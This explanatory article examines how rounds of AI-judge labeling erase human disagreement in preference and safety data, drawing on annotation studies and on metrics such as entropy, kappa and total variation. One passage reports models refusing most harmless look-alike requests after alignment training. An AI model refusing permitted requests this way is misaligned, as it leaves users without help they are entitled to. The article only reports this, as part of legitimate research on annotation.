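# How repeated AI labeling erodes minority and ambiguous judgments

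## What a relabeling round is and what it can lose

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it using judgments about its answers, such as which of two replies is more helpful or whether a message is harmful. People once supplied nearly all of these judgments, but language models now supply many of them, largely because they are cheaper. A model trained on AI judgments often goes on to judge the next batch of answers. A relabeling round is one turn of this cycle, in which a judge labels data, a developer trains a new model on the labels, and the new model becomes the next judge.

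When a question has one right answer, a capable judge can correct mistakes and improve the data. On many other questions, people disagree because the request is vague or because their values and tastes differ. In those cases, a round of AI labeling can make the data show agreement where people were divided.

### One pair, one round

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city. Answer A recommends taking the job and gives reasons. Answer B makes no recommendation and lists questions to think over. Of ten people who compare the answers, six prefer A and four prefer B. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair. The 60/40 split is its label distribution, the share of a population that would give each label. A is the modal answer, the label with the largest share. The four people who chose B hold a minority judgment if they would stand by it on reflection.

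The usual format for preference data doesn't record how annotators split. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and also notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. If ten annotators compare responses A and B, the developer has to turn their ten opinions into one record. A majority vote produces "A preferred" whether most or all of them chose A.

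Another custom is to drop pairs on which annotators disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three annotators compare each pair and the developer discards any pair with less than 70% agreement. Three people can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and 2–1 is 67%, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If three people drawn at random vote on the job question, they agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and 77% of those unanimous votes go to A. Before any AI has labeled anything, the rule has turned a 60% lean among people into a 77% lean among the surviving records.

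Next the developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the most common design, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores sets the probability that A is the better answer:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A difference of about 0.41 corresponds to 60% for A. If the record contains only the label "A preferred", the training error keeps falling as the difference grows past 0.41, unless enough similar pairs have the opposite label. Suppose the trained model gives A 80%. It then labels new pairs of the same kind, with other users and other job offers, and those labels are used to train the next model.

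An AI judge can also replace the ten people at the start. An AI judge is any language model or reward model that picks the best of several answers or assigns an item to a category. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the price of a human comparison at $2 to $5 and that of an AI comparison at a tenth as much. The judge produces a probability for each label, and the developer can record the most probable label, draw one at random according to the probabilities, or keep all the probabilities.

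### Where the loop came from and where it runs

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced this form of training from AI feedback in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. An assistant model wrote two responses to each of many provocative prompts. A second language model, the feedback model, took both responses and one of sixteen written principles, and gave each response a probability. One principle, for example, was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. This produced 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness. The team added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then trained the assistant by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. Human raters found the result less harmful than assistants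 trained on human harm labels, which partly explains why the method spread.

Whereas that was a single pass, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the cycle. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than forty public sources and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. The first stage took eight rounds and covered roughly a million pairs. Human annotators, who could use search engines and AI tools, labeled a "gold" set, and a group of language models labeled a "silver" set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on silver labels, tested it on gold ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. The language models then labeled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt.

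No person labeled anything in the second stage. The best reward model from the first stage checked tens of millions of pairs that already had labels. If it gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance of being the better response, the pair kept its label. Otherwise, the language models made the final decision. A further filter compared labels with the scores of a reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified, of which there were fewer than 500,000.

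If the job question is labeled A and the reward model puts A at 60%, it passes, just as it would at 99%. If it is labeled B, it goes to the language models as a suspected error. In the first stage, it might never have reached a human annotator, since the team prioritized pairs that language models had tagged as objective and uncontroversial. The team also threw out pairs when an annotator could not determine which answer was better.

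In early experiments, Liu and colleagues saw that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text format. People who checked a sample from the second stage agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Without human labels, the rounds stalled at a benchmark score of about 74, compared with 83 for the full recipe. But the gains came on benchmarks where most pairs have one correct choice, and the team concedes that its annotation protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences". Language models working without human guidance matched the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs but only 63% of subjective ones, where people differ most.

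Other teams now use these reward models as judges. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) scored five answers to each prompt with one of them and used the resulting rankings as targets for training other language models. They kept only rankings whose neighboring scores were far enough apart, a rule that removes close calls like the job question.

*PerSPL* (2026) uses an even tighter loop. The reward model labels comparisons that no person has labeled, the developers reset it to random values and retrain it on a mix of human labels and its own, and the process repeats. The method keeps separate labels for each user, so a loop need not combine everyone's judgments into one opinion. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does combine them. The reward model from the last round checks the next round's data, a panel of AI models votes on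 the mismatches, and the team discards ties. Anthropic, a frontier AI company, wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude produces "rankings of possible responses" that can help train future versions of Claude.

Many pipelines run only the first half of the cycle, in which one model labels data for training another. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model family whose developers used an outside model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge. The trained model does not become the next labeler unless someone chooses it to score data, as Haldar and colleagues did with Skywork's model.

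### How much disagreement a label distribution holds

Label entropy puts a number on the spread. For two labels, with p as the share of people who choose A,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 at an even split. For the job question, it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or 0.97. Some researchers instead use the variance p(1 − p), which rises and falls with entropy. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*

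| Label distribution | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Entropy changes slowly near an even split and quickly near unanimity. Going from 60/40 to 80/20 halves the minority and lowers entropy by 0.25 bits, while going from 90/10 to 99/1 lowers it by 0.39 bits. A modest drop in entropy can therefore accompany a large drop in the number of people in the minority. Entropy is also the same whether a population splits 80/20 for A or for B. Ni and colleagues make the same point about variance, which is why they also compare the shares directly.

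### Three kinds of loss

Relabeling most obviously loses the spread of judgments within one item. When a 60/40 split becomes "A preferred", the item's recorded entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0. Numerical ratings can also lose this spread, but less visibly. For the Swiss open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), developers kept the prompts of an existing preference dataset, discarded its responses and preference labels, and had a large language model rate new answers from 1 to 5. The judge assigns a probability to each of the five ratings, and the developers keep the probability-weighted average. An answer with even odds of a 1 or a 5 therefore scores 3, the same as an answer certain to get a 3. If those odds reflected a split between readers who loved the answer and readers who detested it, the record would show only a mediocre answer.

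A dataset can also lose the balance of its labels. If a hundred pairs like the job question each have a 60/40 lean toward the recommendation, and one randomly chosen person labels each pair, about sixty records will favor the recommendation and forty will favor the list of questions. No single record shows this split, but a model trained on all hundred can recover it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a filter in which an AI judge evaluates every pair and the developers discard each example where the judge's preference contradicts the existing label. If the judge favored the recommendation every time, this filter would remove the forty dissenting records and leave sixty unanimous ones, without changing any labels. The paper's dataset includes a good deal of mathematics and code, where a contradiction often does point to an error, so the filter has a sensible purpose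 there, but it has no way to treat the job question differently.

A relabeling round can also preserve the overall balance between labels while losing the spread of judgments on each item. Suppose fifty of the hundred pairs lean 60/40 toward recommendations and the other fifty lean 60/40 toward questions. Majority voting erases the disagreement on every pair, yet the dataset still splits fifty-fifty.

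The third loss is in the variety of the final model's answers. Narrowed labels can cause it, but so can training for a high score on its own, because once a model finds one answer that scores well, little in the training rewards it for keeping others. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistants for too long, the assistants began to put stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", into replies to most provocative prompts.

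However, a model's answers can change greatly without becoming less varied. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) cites figures from the Apertus 1.5 developers on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them before alignment training and 81.5% after it, while the larger model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the rise came during training on AI-judged preferences, but without a matching run on human labels, nobody can say how much of it the AI judge caused. The entropy of the smaller model's split between refusing and answering across these requests rose from 0.22 bits to 0.69, which means the split became more even.

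### What a judge's 60% means

Suppose AI judges put the job question at 60% for A and developers keep that number. Whether this protects the minority depends on what the 60% represents, which could be the judges' uncertainty about which answer is better or their estimate of how many people would choose A.

A judge can work properly and still give a probability that differs from the human split. On a hard arithmetic problem, it may give one solution 60% because it cannot determine which is correct, although any two people with a calculator would agree. On the job question, where people split 60/40 in favor of A, a judge that estimates the split exactly should put nearly 100% on A if asked which answer most people prefer.

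*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) observes that most methods test a model's uncertainty against correctness, although on subjective tasks much of the uncertainty comes from the item and from differences between people. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) defines a calibrated judge as one whose confidence matches how often it is right. By that standard, judges tend to be overconfident, which makes ambiguous cases harder to spot.

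A developer can miss disagreement within a panel of judges by averaging their uncertainties instead of their probabilities. If six judges give A 95% and four give B 95%, each judge is only 5% unsure, and so is the average judge, but the panel's mean probability for A is 59%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes this distinction for its own baseline measure, which stays low when confident judges contradict one another.

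Ni and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model to predict human labels for hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences. They either asked what proportion of annotators would give a label, or asked for the most likely human label ten times and counted the answers. Across 120 matched comparisons, asking for the proportion came closer to the human shares 92.5% of the time on ordinary items and 98.3% of the time on items with strong disagreement. But it was better at predicting the majority label only 28.3% of the time. A developer who chooses the question that best predicts the majority label will therefore usually choose the one that describes the minority less accurately.

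A recorded 60% may also come from a limit imposed on the model's probabilities rather than from either kind of estimate. When Bai and colleagues let their feedback model reason in writing before it chose, it usually stated its choice in the reasoning, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on those probabilities gave more extreme responses. The researchers then limited every such probability to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than a limit of 20% to 80%. A pair that the model had judged at 99% was therefore recorded as 60/40 in the training data. That label has the same entropy as the job question, but it doesn't reflect any disagreement among people.

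## Why people disagree about preference and safety labels

A 60/40 split among people needs as much interpretation as a judge's 60%. The four people who preferred the list of questions about the job offer may have read the request differently from the other six, or read it the same way but cared more about caution. One of them may have clicked on the wrong answer. A majority vote treats all these disagreements alike, although a developer would want to keep some and correct others.

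In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how often people disagree and why. They obtained the individual judgments behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously published only combined labels.

### How often annotators split

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. They could mark a slight or significant preference for either response, or call a tie. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four held a graduate degree in a relevant field. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia's dataset of about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

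A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. By this count, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The team also calculated weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

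κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa here squares the distance between two judgments, so large disagreements count much more than small ones. It is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so disagreement, weighted this way, was 73% of what randomly pairing the judgments would produce for MultiPref and 61% for HelpSteer2.

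Even these rates miss many divided questions, because a panel of three or four people is a small sample. If 90% of a population prefers A, four people drawn at random will all agree 66% of the time, and the pair will look uncontroversial. If 80% prefers A, a panel of four will show some disagreement 59% of the time, compared with 48% for a panel of three. Part of the gap between the two datasets may therefore come from panel size.

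### What they disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
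| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response covered the things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. An annotator could choose either without making a mistake.

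People disagree about both whether a model should refuse a request and how it should refuse. When a user asked what to put in a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response refused and the other welcomed the question. Such choices between helping and refusing account for only 5% of MultiPref's diverging pairs. Pairs in which both responses refuse account for 20%, so annotators who agree that a model should refuse often disagree about how. A safety label that records only whether the model refused would not show this disagreement.

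The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to its prompts. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took more than 95% of the prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and told annotators to flag unsafe content. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. HelpSteer2's annotators might also have disagreed about safety if they had seen those prompts.

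Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most of the disagreement and that annotator mistakes explain much less. The exact shares are less certain than that conclusion. When three of the researchers labeled 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6. They also inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators to explain their choices, so a misclick on the necklace pair would have looked like a disagreement about length.

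### Ambiguous items, contested items and slips

The ten categories mostly describe how two responses differ, but whether a minority label belongs in the data depends more on why the annotator gave it.

An ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading. In an example from HelpSteer2, a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. The user may have wanted either, and a single annotator could accept both.

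People understand a contested item the same way but judge it differently. For example, a MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected physical discipline altogether and the other listed some methods. People can disagree about which response is better because they have different views on how to treat animals. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly attributes disagreement under identical instructions to annotators weighing competing values differently.

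A slip is a label that the annotator would withdraw on a second look. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group (a number whose powers produce every member). One response recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which instead finds prime numbers. An annotator who preferred that response because it read well would presumably change the label once someone pointed out the mistake.

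More detail from the user would help distinguish ambiguous items from contested ones. If the user had asked for a simulated command line, most of the disagreement about PostgreSQL would probably have disappeared, but people would still disagree about pets even if the question were clearer. Many items are both ambiguous and contested. Someone who prefers the short necklace answer may like short answers, or may guess that this user is in a hurry. Ambiguity can also divide people along group lines. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes cases in which people with different identities systematically interpret the same text differently.

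The "errors" row in the table covers pairs in which a response contains a mistake, not labeling mistakes by annotators. Some annotators may have missed the mistake, while others saw it and thought it minor, a judgment they could defend.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looked directly for labeling errors by having people judge their own earlier labels. The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator decides whether one statement makes another true, makes it false or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 items, giving each item as many labels as they saw fit and writing a reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's anonymized reasons and marked whether each one made sense for its label.

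The annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89%. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. Removing these errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so about two thirds of the labels beyond the first on each item remained. The team had chosen items with a history of disagreement, so ordinary data would give different figures. The annotators also saw one another's reasons, which may have persuaded some of them to withdraw labels. On one item, an annotator withdrew a label that two of the other three still found reasonable.

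Researchers who study language data have argued for years that disagreement between annotators carries information. Statistical methods dating back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene assume that each item has one true label and estimate how reliable each annotator is. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2013 that disagreement can instead be a sign that an item is vague or ambiguous. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 people label each of nearly 500 inference items and found splits that they could not dismiss as noise. ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset, contains 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, most of which stayed divided, according to Weber-Genzel and colleagues. With 100 people, a 60/40 split has a margin of error of about ten points, so a minority of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance in who took part.

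Plank named disagreement among annotators "human label variation" in 2022, but researchers still dispute how much of it to treat as noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) applies the idea to preference data, where annotators may weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently without any of them being wrong. The paper also cites an analysis that found major model developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whose disagreements a dataset could have captured.

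### What a forced choice hides

A count of everyone's labels may not preserve their disagreement, because it depends on which answers the annotators could give. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine rating indeterminacy, their term for when a single rater finds more than one label reasonable for an item. Many rating tasks force a choice, so a person who could accept both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a comment has to pick one. A task could instead let raters mark every label that could reasonably apply, which the researchers call a response set.

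In one worked example, 30% of raters accept both answers to a yes-or-no question and pick either with equal probability when forced to choose. Another 20% accept only yes, and 50% accept only no. The forced choices are then 35% yes and 65% no. Response sets, which record every answer a rater accepts, would show that 50% accept yes and 80% accept no. A soft label of 35/65 would match the forced choices exactly but understate how many raters accept yes.

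Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work backward from the forced choices to the response sets unless the task tells raters what to do when several labels fit. Infinitely many patterns of acceptance produce the same split. Here are four that produce 35/65:

| Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | What those who accept both choose | Total who accept yes | Total who accept no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
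| 35% | 65% | 0% | – | 35% | 65% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | Yes or no equally often | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | Yes or no equally often | 70% | 100% |
| 35% | 35% | 30% | Always no | 65% | 65% |

A 30-point lead for "no" in a forced choice can reflect very different opinions. If nobody accepts both labels, the population is firmly divided. If 70% accept both, nobody objects to "no". If 30% accept both but always choose "no", the two labels are equally acceptable, and the lead comes entirely from how people choose when either label would do. The problem is worst for ambiguous items like the PostgreSQL request. The forced choice comes closer to the real division on contested items, where few people accept both labels.

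The researchers recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" option with clear instructions for its use. MultiPref has a tie option. In the version of the dataset that *ResponseRank* used, 26% of annotations were ties, which it ignored in both training and testing.

### What developers remove before an AI labels anything

MultiPref's official labels come from a majority vote. If four people choose between A and B on the job question and the developer drops ties, A gets 73% of the remaining records, close to the 77% under the unanimity rule. For training, *ResponseRank* instead drew one of the four annotations at random, which tends to preserve the overall balance of labels.

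Labels decided by a narrow majority are also fragile. When the margin is one vote, removing one annotator can change the label, and *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) shows that such changes can reorder the ranking of AI systems. Their alternative keeps probabilities for the possible labels instead of picking one. Like Dawid and Skene, however, they assume that every item has a true grade, which annotators perceive more or less reliably. This assumption fits items that annotators mislabeled by mistake better than items whose correct label is contested.

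Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2 much more heavily. Three annotators scored each response, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it. The team then kept only the three annotations that agreed most. If the first three people give a response 1, 5 and 5, and the next two give it 1 and 5, the rule keeps the three 5s. The recorded scores then agree perfectly, even though two of the five people gave the response the lowest possible score.

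The vendor that supplied the annotators also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Altogether, the published dataset leaves out about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness scores, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because the team had also clarified its guidelines.

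Wang and colleagues found in early tests that agreement among annotators was crucial for training. A reward model trained on the filtered data later scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time, though every prompt in that benchmark has one response already marked as better. They acknowledged that some differences between annotators came from subjectivity or individual preference rather than misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues could measure these differences only because they had access to annotations the public release left out.

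For its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia collected three to five preferences per pair from a pool of more than 6,400 people, on a scale with no option for a tie. The team again kept the three that agreed most, and excluded pairs on which even those three were far apart, because the task might be "overly subjective" or the annotators might have missed something. Pairs whose three preferences averaged out to a tie stayed in the public release, but the team did not train its reward models on them. Kappa reached 0.890, which the team attributes partly to removing outliers and pairs with high disagreement.

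## Why accuracy and agreement scores do not show lost disagreement

A developer could keep every annotator's vote and still choose a judge that never gives the minority answer. Developers usually compare judges by how often they match the majority label or agree with people, and both scores rise as a judge gives the minority answer less often. Ni and colleagues observe that evaluations of AI annotators typically use only majority labels.

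### A thousand items and two judges

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, each with two possible labels. People all agree on 700 of them. On each of the other 300, they split 60/40, as they did on the job question. A modal judge always gives the majority's label. A sampling judge draws its label at random from the true distribution of human labels, so on a divided item it gives the majority's label 60% of the time.

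The modal judge has a majority-label accuracy of 100%, and its answers to any one item have zero entropy. The sampling judge matches the majority on all 700 unanimous items and about 180 of the divided ones, for an accuracy of 88%. It gives the minority answer on the other 120 or so, which the modal judge never does.

Scoring against a randomly chosen person's label instead of the majority vote still favors the modal judge. On a divided item, the modal judge agrees with that person 60% of the time. The sampling judge agrees 52% of the time, because both can pick the majority answer (0.6 × 0.6) or the minority one (0.4 × 0.4). Over the whole test set, the modal judge scores 88.0% and the sampling judge 85.6%.

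Two randomly chosen people agree 85.6% of the time. A developer who compares this figure with how often the modal judge agrees with people would conclude that the judge does better than a human.

The reason is a line of algebra. If a share p of people choose A and the judge chooses A with probability q, then

agreement = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

Whenever p is above one half, whether the split is 51/49 or 90/10, agreement rises linearly with q and peaks at q = 1. The modal judge still scores higher than the sampling judge after correcting for chance. If each label is the majority answer on half the items, kappa is 0.76 for the modal judge and 0.71 for the sampling judge.

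Calibration checks can go wrong in the same way. The usual check compares a judge's stated confidence with how often it matches the majority label. Suppose 60% of people choose the majority label on each item, and a judge always picks that label. The judge appears underconfident by 40 points if it reports 60% confidence, and perfectly calibrated if it reports 100%. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) proposes a different standard, under which a model is calibrated on an item if its probability for each label equals the share of people who choose that label.

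### Measures that register the loss

The most direct measure is total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between the human shares and the judge's probabilities on one item and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |human share of label k − judge's probability of label k|

With two labels, this is the difference between the two figures for A. The modal judge is off by 0.4 on each divided item and by 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.12. A judge that reports 60/40 on the divided items scores 0. Some researchers leave out the ½, which doubles the numbers.

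Measuring total variation requires the judge's probabilities or many answers per item. A single answer from the sampling judge looks like a 100/0 distribution, and its average distance from the human split is 0.48, worse than the modal judge's 0.40. With ten answers per item, the sampling judge's average distance falls to 0.12.

The log score, also known as cross-entropy, penalizes a judge for each human label according to how unlikely the judge considered it. On a divided item, a judge that puts probability q on the majority label scores

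−0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q)

A lower log score is better, and unlike agreement, the score is best when q is 0.6, where it equals the entropy of the human split, 0.97 bits. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At q = 0.95 the score is 1.77 bits, and at q = 1 it is infinite, because the judge assigns zero probability to an answer that 40% of people give. The score's weakness is that a few extreme probabilities can decide a comparison between judges. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 increases total variation only from 0.390 to 0.399, but it increases the log score from 2.67 bits to 3.99.

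Variance correlation measures whether a judge's uncertainty is higher on the items that divide people more. For each item, the developer calculates p(1 − p) from the human shares and from the judge's probabilities, then correlates the two lists. In an example from Ni and colleagues, 40% of people choose a label on one item and 50% on another, while a model predicts 10% and 20%. The correlation is perfect even though the model greatly understates the disagreement.

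A model's predictions can also have a small total distance from the human shares and still correlate poorly with them. If the human shares for two items are 33% and 40%, a model that predicts 40% and 33% is closer on average than one that predicts 15% and 40%, but it is more uncertain about the first item, while humans disagree more about the second.

Developers can also compare the judge's entropy with people's, preferably grouping items by how much people agree. Three more judges show why the grouping matters and what the other measures miss. An overconfident judge puts 95% on the majority label of every divided item. A reversed judge reports the 60/40 split on those items as 40/60. A misplaced judge reports 60/40 on 300 of the unanimous items and 100% for the majority label on the divided ones.

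| Judge | Average total variation | Log score on divided items | Variance correlation | Average entropy | Entropy on unanimous items | Entropy on divided items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (60/40) | 0 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Modal | 0.12 | infinite | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.105 | 1.77 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Reversed | 0.06 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Misplaced | 0.24 | infinite | −0.43 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0 |

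The misplaced judge has the same average entropy as people, although it is sure wherever they are divided and unsure on many items where they agree. Grouping the items reveals this mismatch. Averaging the absolute entropy gaps across items, as *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) does, also reveals it. The misplaced judge's average gap is 0.58 bits when calculated this way, but 0 when positive and negative gaps are allowed to cancel.

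The reversed judge passes every entropy check, has a perfect variance correlation, and has a lower total variation than the overconfident judge, even though its modal answer is the minority's on all 300 divided items. Majority-label accuracy would reveal this, because the judge's modal answers would score only 70%. Accuracy is therefore still worth reporting alongside other measures.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a milder form of the misplaced judge's problem in trained models. Using ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item, Kohli trained some models on the share of people who chose each label and others with label smoothing. Smoothing is a common technique that moves a fixed amount of probability away from the recorded label on every item, ambiguous or not. The smoothed models' entropy correlated with human entropy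 at about 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.643 for the models trained on the human shares. Kohli attributed the gap to smoothing's failure to separate ambiguous items from clear ones.

A panel's votes can also have low entropy when the judges are unsure, because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* notes, the entropy depends only on how the votes split. If nine judges each give A a 60% probability and vote for the answer they think most likely, the vote is 9–0 and its entropy is 0.

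All these measures treat the human votes as the target. A judge therefore scores better by reproducing any mistakes in those votes, as well as the choices annotators were forced to make when they could have accepted several labels but had to pick one.

### Judges that agree with each other

Developers often have few human votes, so they may take agreement among several AI judges as a sign that the labels are sound. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. The 42 include trained and specially prompted versions of the same models. One benchmark had separate scores from three people for each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Five of the judges also scored those answers.

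The team correlated the scores of two judges, of two people, and of a judge and a person:

| Rubric | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two rubrics as subjective. Task quality measures whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check. On the subjective rubrics, the judges agree with each other almost exactly as much as people agree with each other, but they agree with people much less. A developer who looked only at agreement among the judges would see nothing wrong.

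These percentages are fair because every correlation compares one rater with one other rater. Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several people, which is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. For task quality, using this average raised the correlation between judges and people from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people, even though the judges' scores had not changed.

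The team also held out one person, averaged the other two, and compared both the judge and the held-out person with that average. They expressed each correlation r as an angle, arccos |r|, which is 0° for a perfect correlation and 90° for none. The judges were further from the average than the held-out person was, by 4.3° on task quality, 9.3° on hallucinations, and 11.0° on linguistic acceptability.

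Even a judge that reached 100% of the human level might have erased the minority. On linguistic acceptability, people's scores correlate with each other at 0.357. If people's departures from the average opinion are independent of one another, a judge that gave each answer its exact average human score would correlate with a single person at the square root of 0.357, or about 0.60. Like the modal judge, it would agree with people far more than they agree with each other, but its scores would not show how people differ. The five judges fall short of people's agreement with each other, which is well below what a judge could reach by reporting only the average.

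Adding judges helped less where the rubric was subjective. On task quality, the average of two judges was already closer to the human reference than the held-out person was. For the other two rubrics, the team used combinations of up to five judges to project that no number of similar judges would come as close as the held-out person, though the projected shortfall for hallucinations was under 1°.

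The second benchmark, on community health, asked judges to choose the better of two answers, which is closer to preference labeling. Kappa was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people. Training three open models on human labels from this benchmark widened the spread of their scores from 0.32 to 1.08 times the human spread, yet left their angle to the human scores at 87–88°. This spread is the variation in scores across answers, not disagreement over one answer, but as with the misplaced judge, it shows that a model can have the right amount of variation in the wrong places.

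The contrast between subjective and checkable questions is based on only one checkable rubric. It also varied by language, with a large shortfall in agreement with people in Bengali and almost none in Telugu. Mukherjee and colleagues cannot say whether the judges miss what people care about or give it less weight, and they do not rule out that noisy labels partly explain the shortfall.

### Choosing a judge by its agreement score

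Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on eleven rating tasks, such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, and picked the best judge according to various agreement measures. Then they checked how well each chosen judge filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by standard forced-choice scores did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets, the lists of every label a rater would accept.

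In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, ranking by the standard score failed badly on the toxicity task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on that score and Mistral Small came seventh. But Mistral Small was the best at matching people's decisions about which comments to filter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse.

Guerdan and colleagues trace such reversals to differences in how people and models choose when more than one label seems reasonable. Suppose a website removes any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic. For one comment, 35% of people choose "toxic" when they must pick one label, but 50% would accept it. Two AI judges both choose "not toxic" when they must pick, which matches the majority label. However, the first would accept "toxic" 35% of the time and the second 50%, so only the second would lead the site to remove the comment, as the human ratings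 would. In a fluency task, models that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

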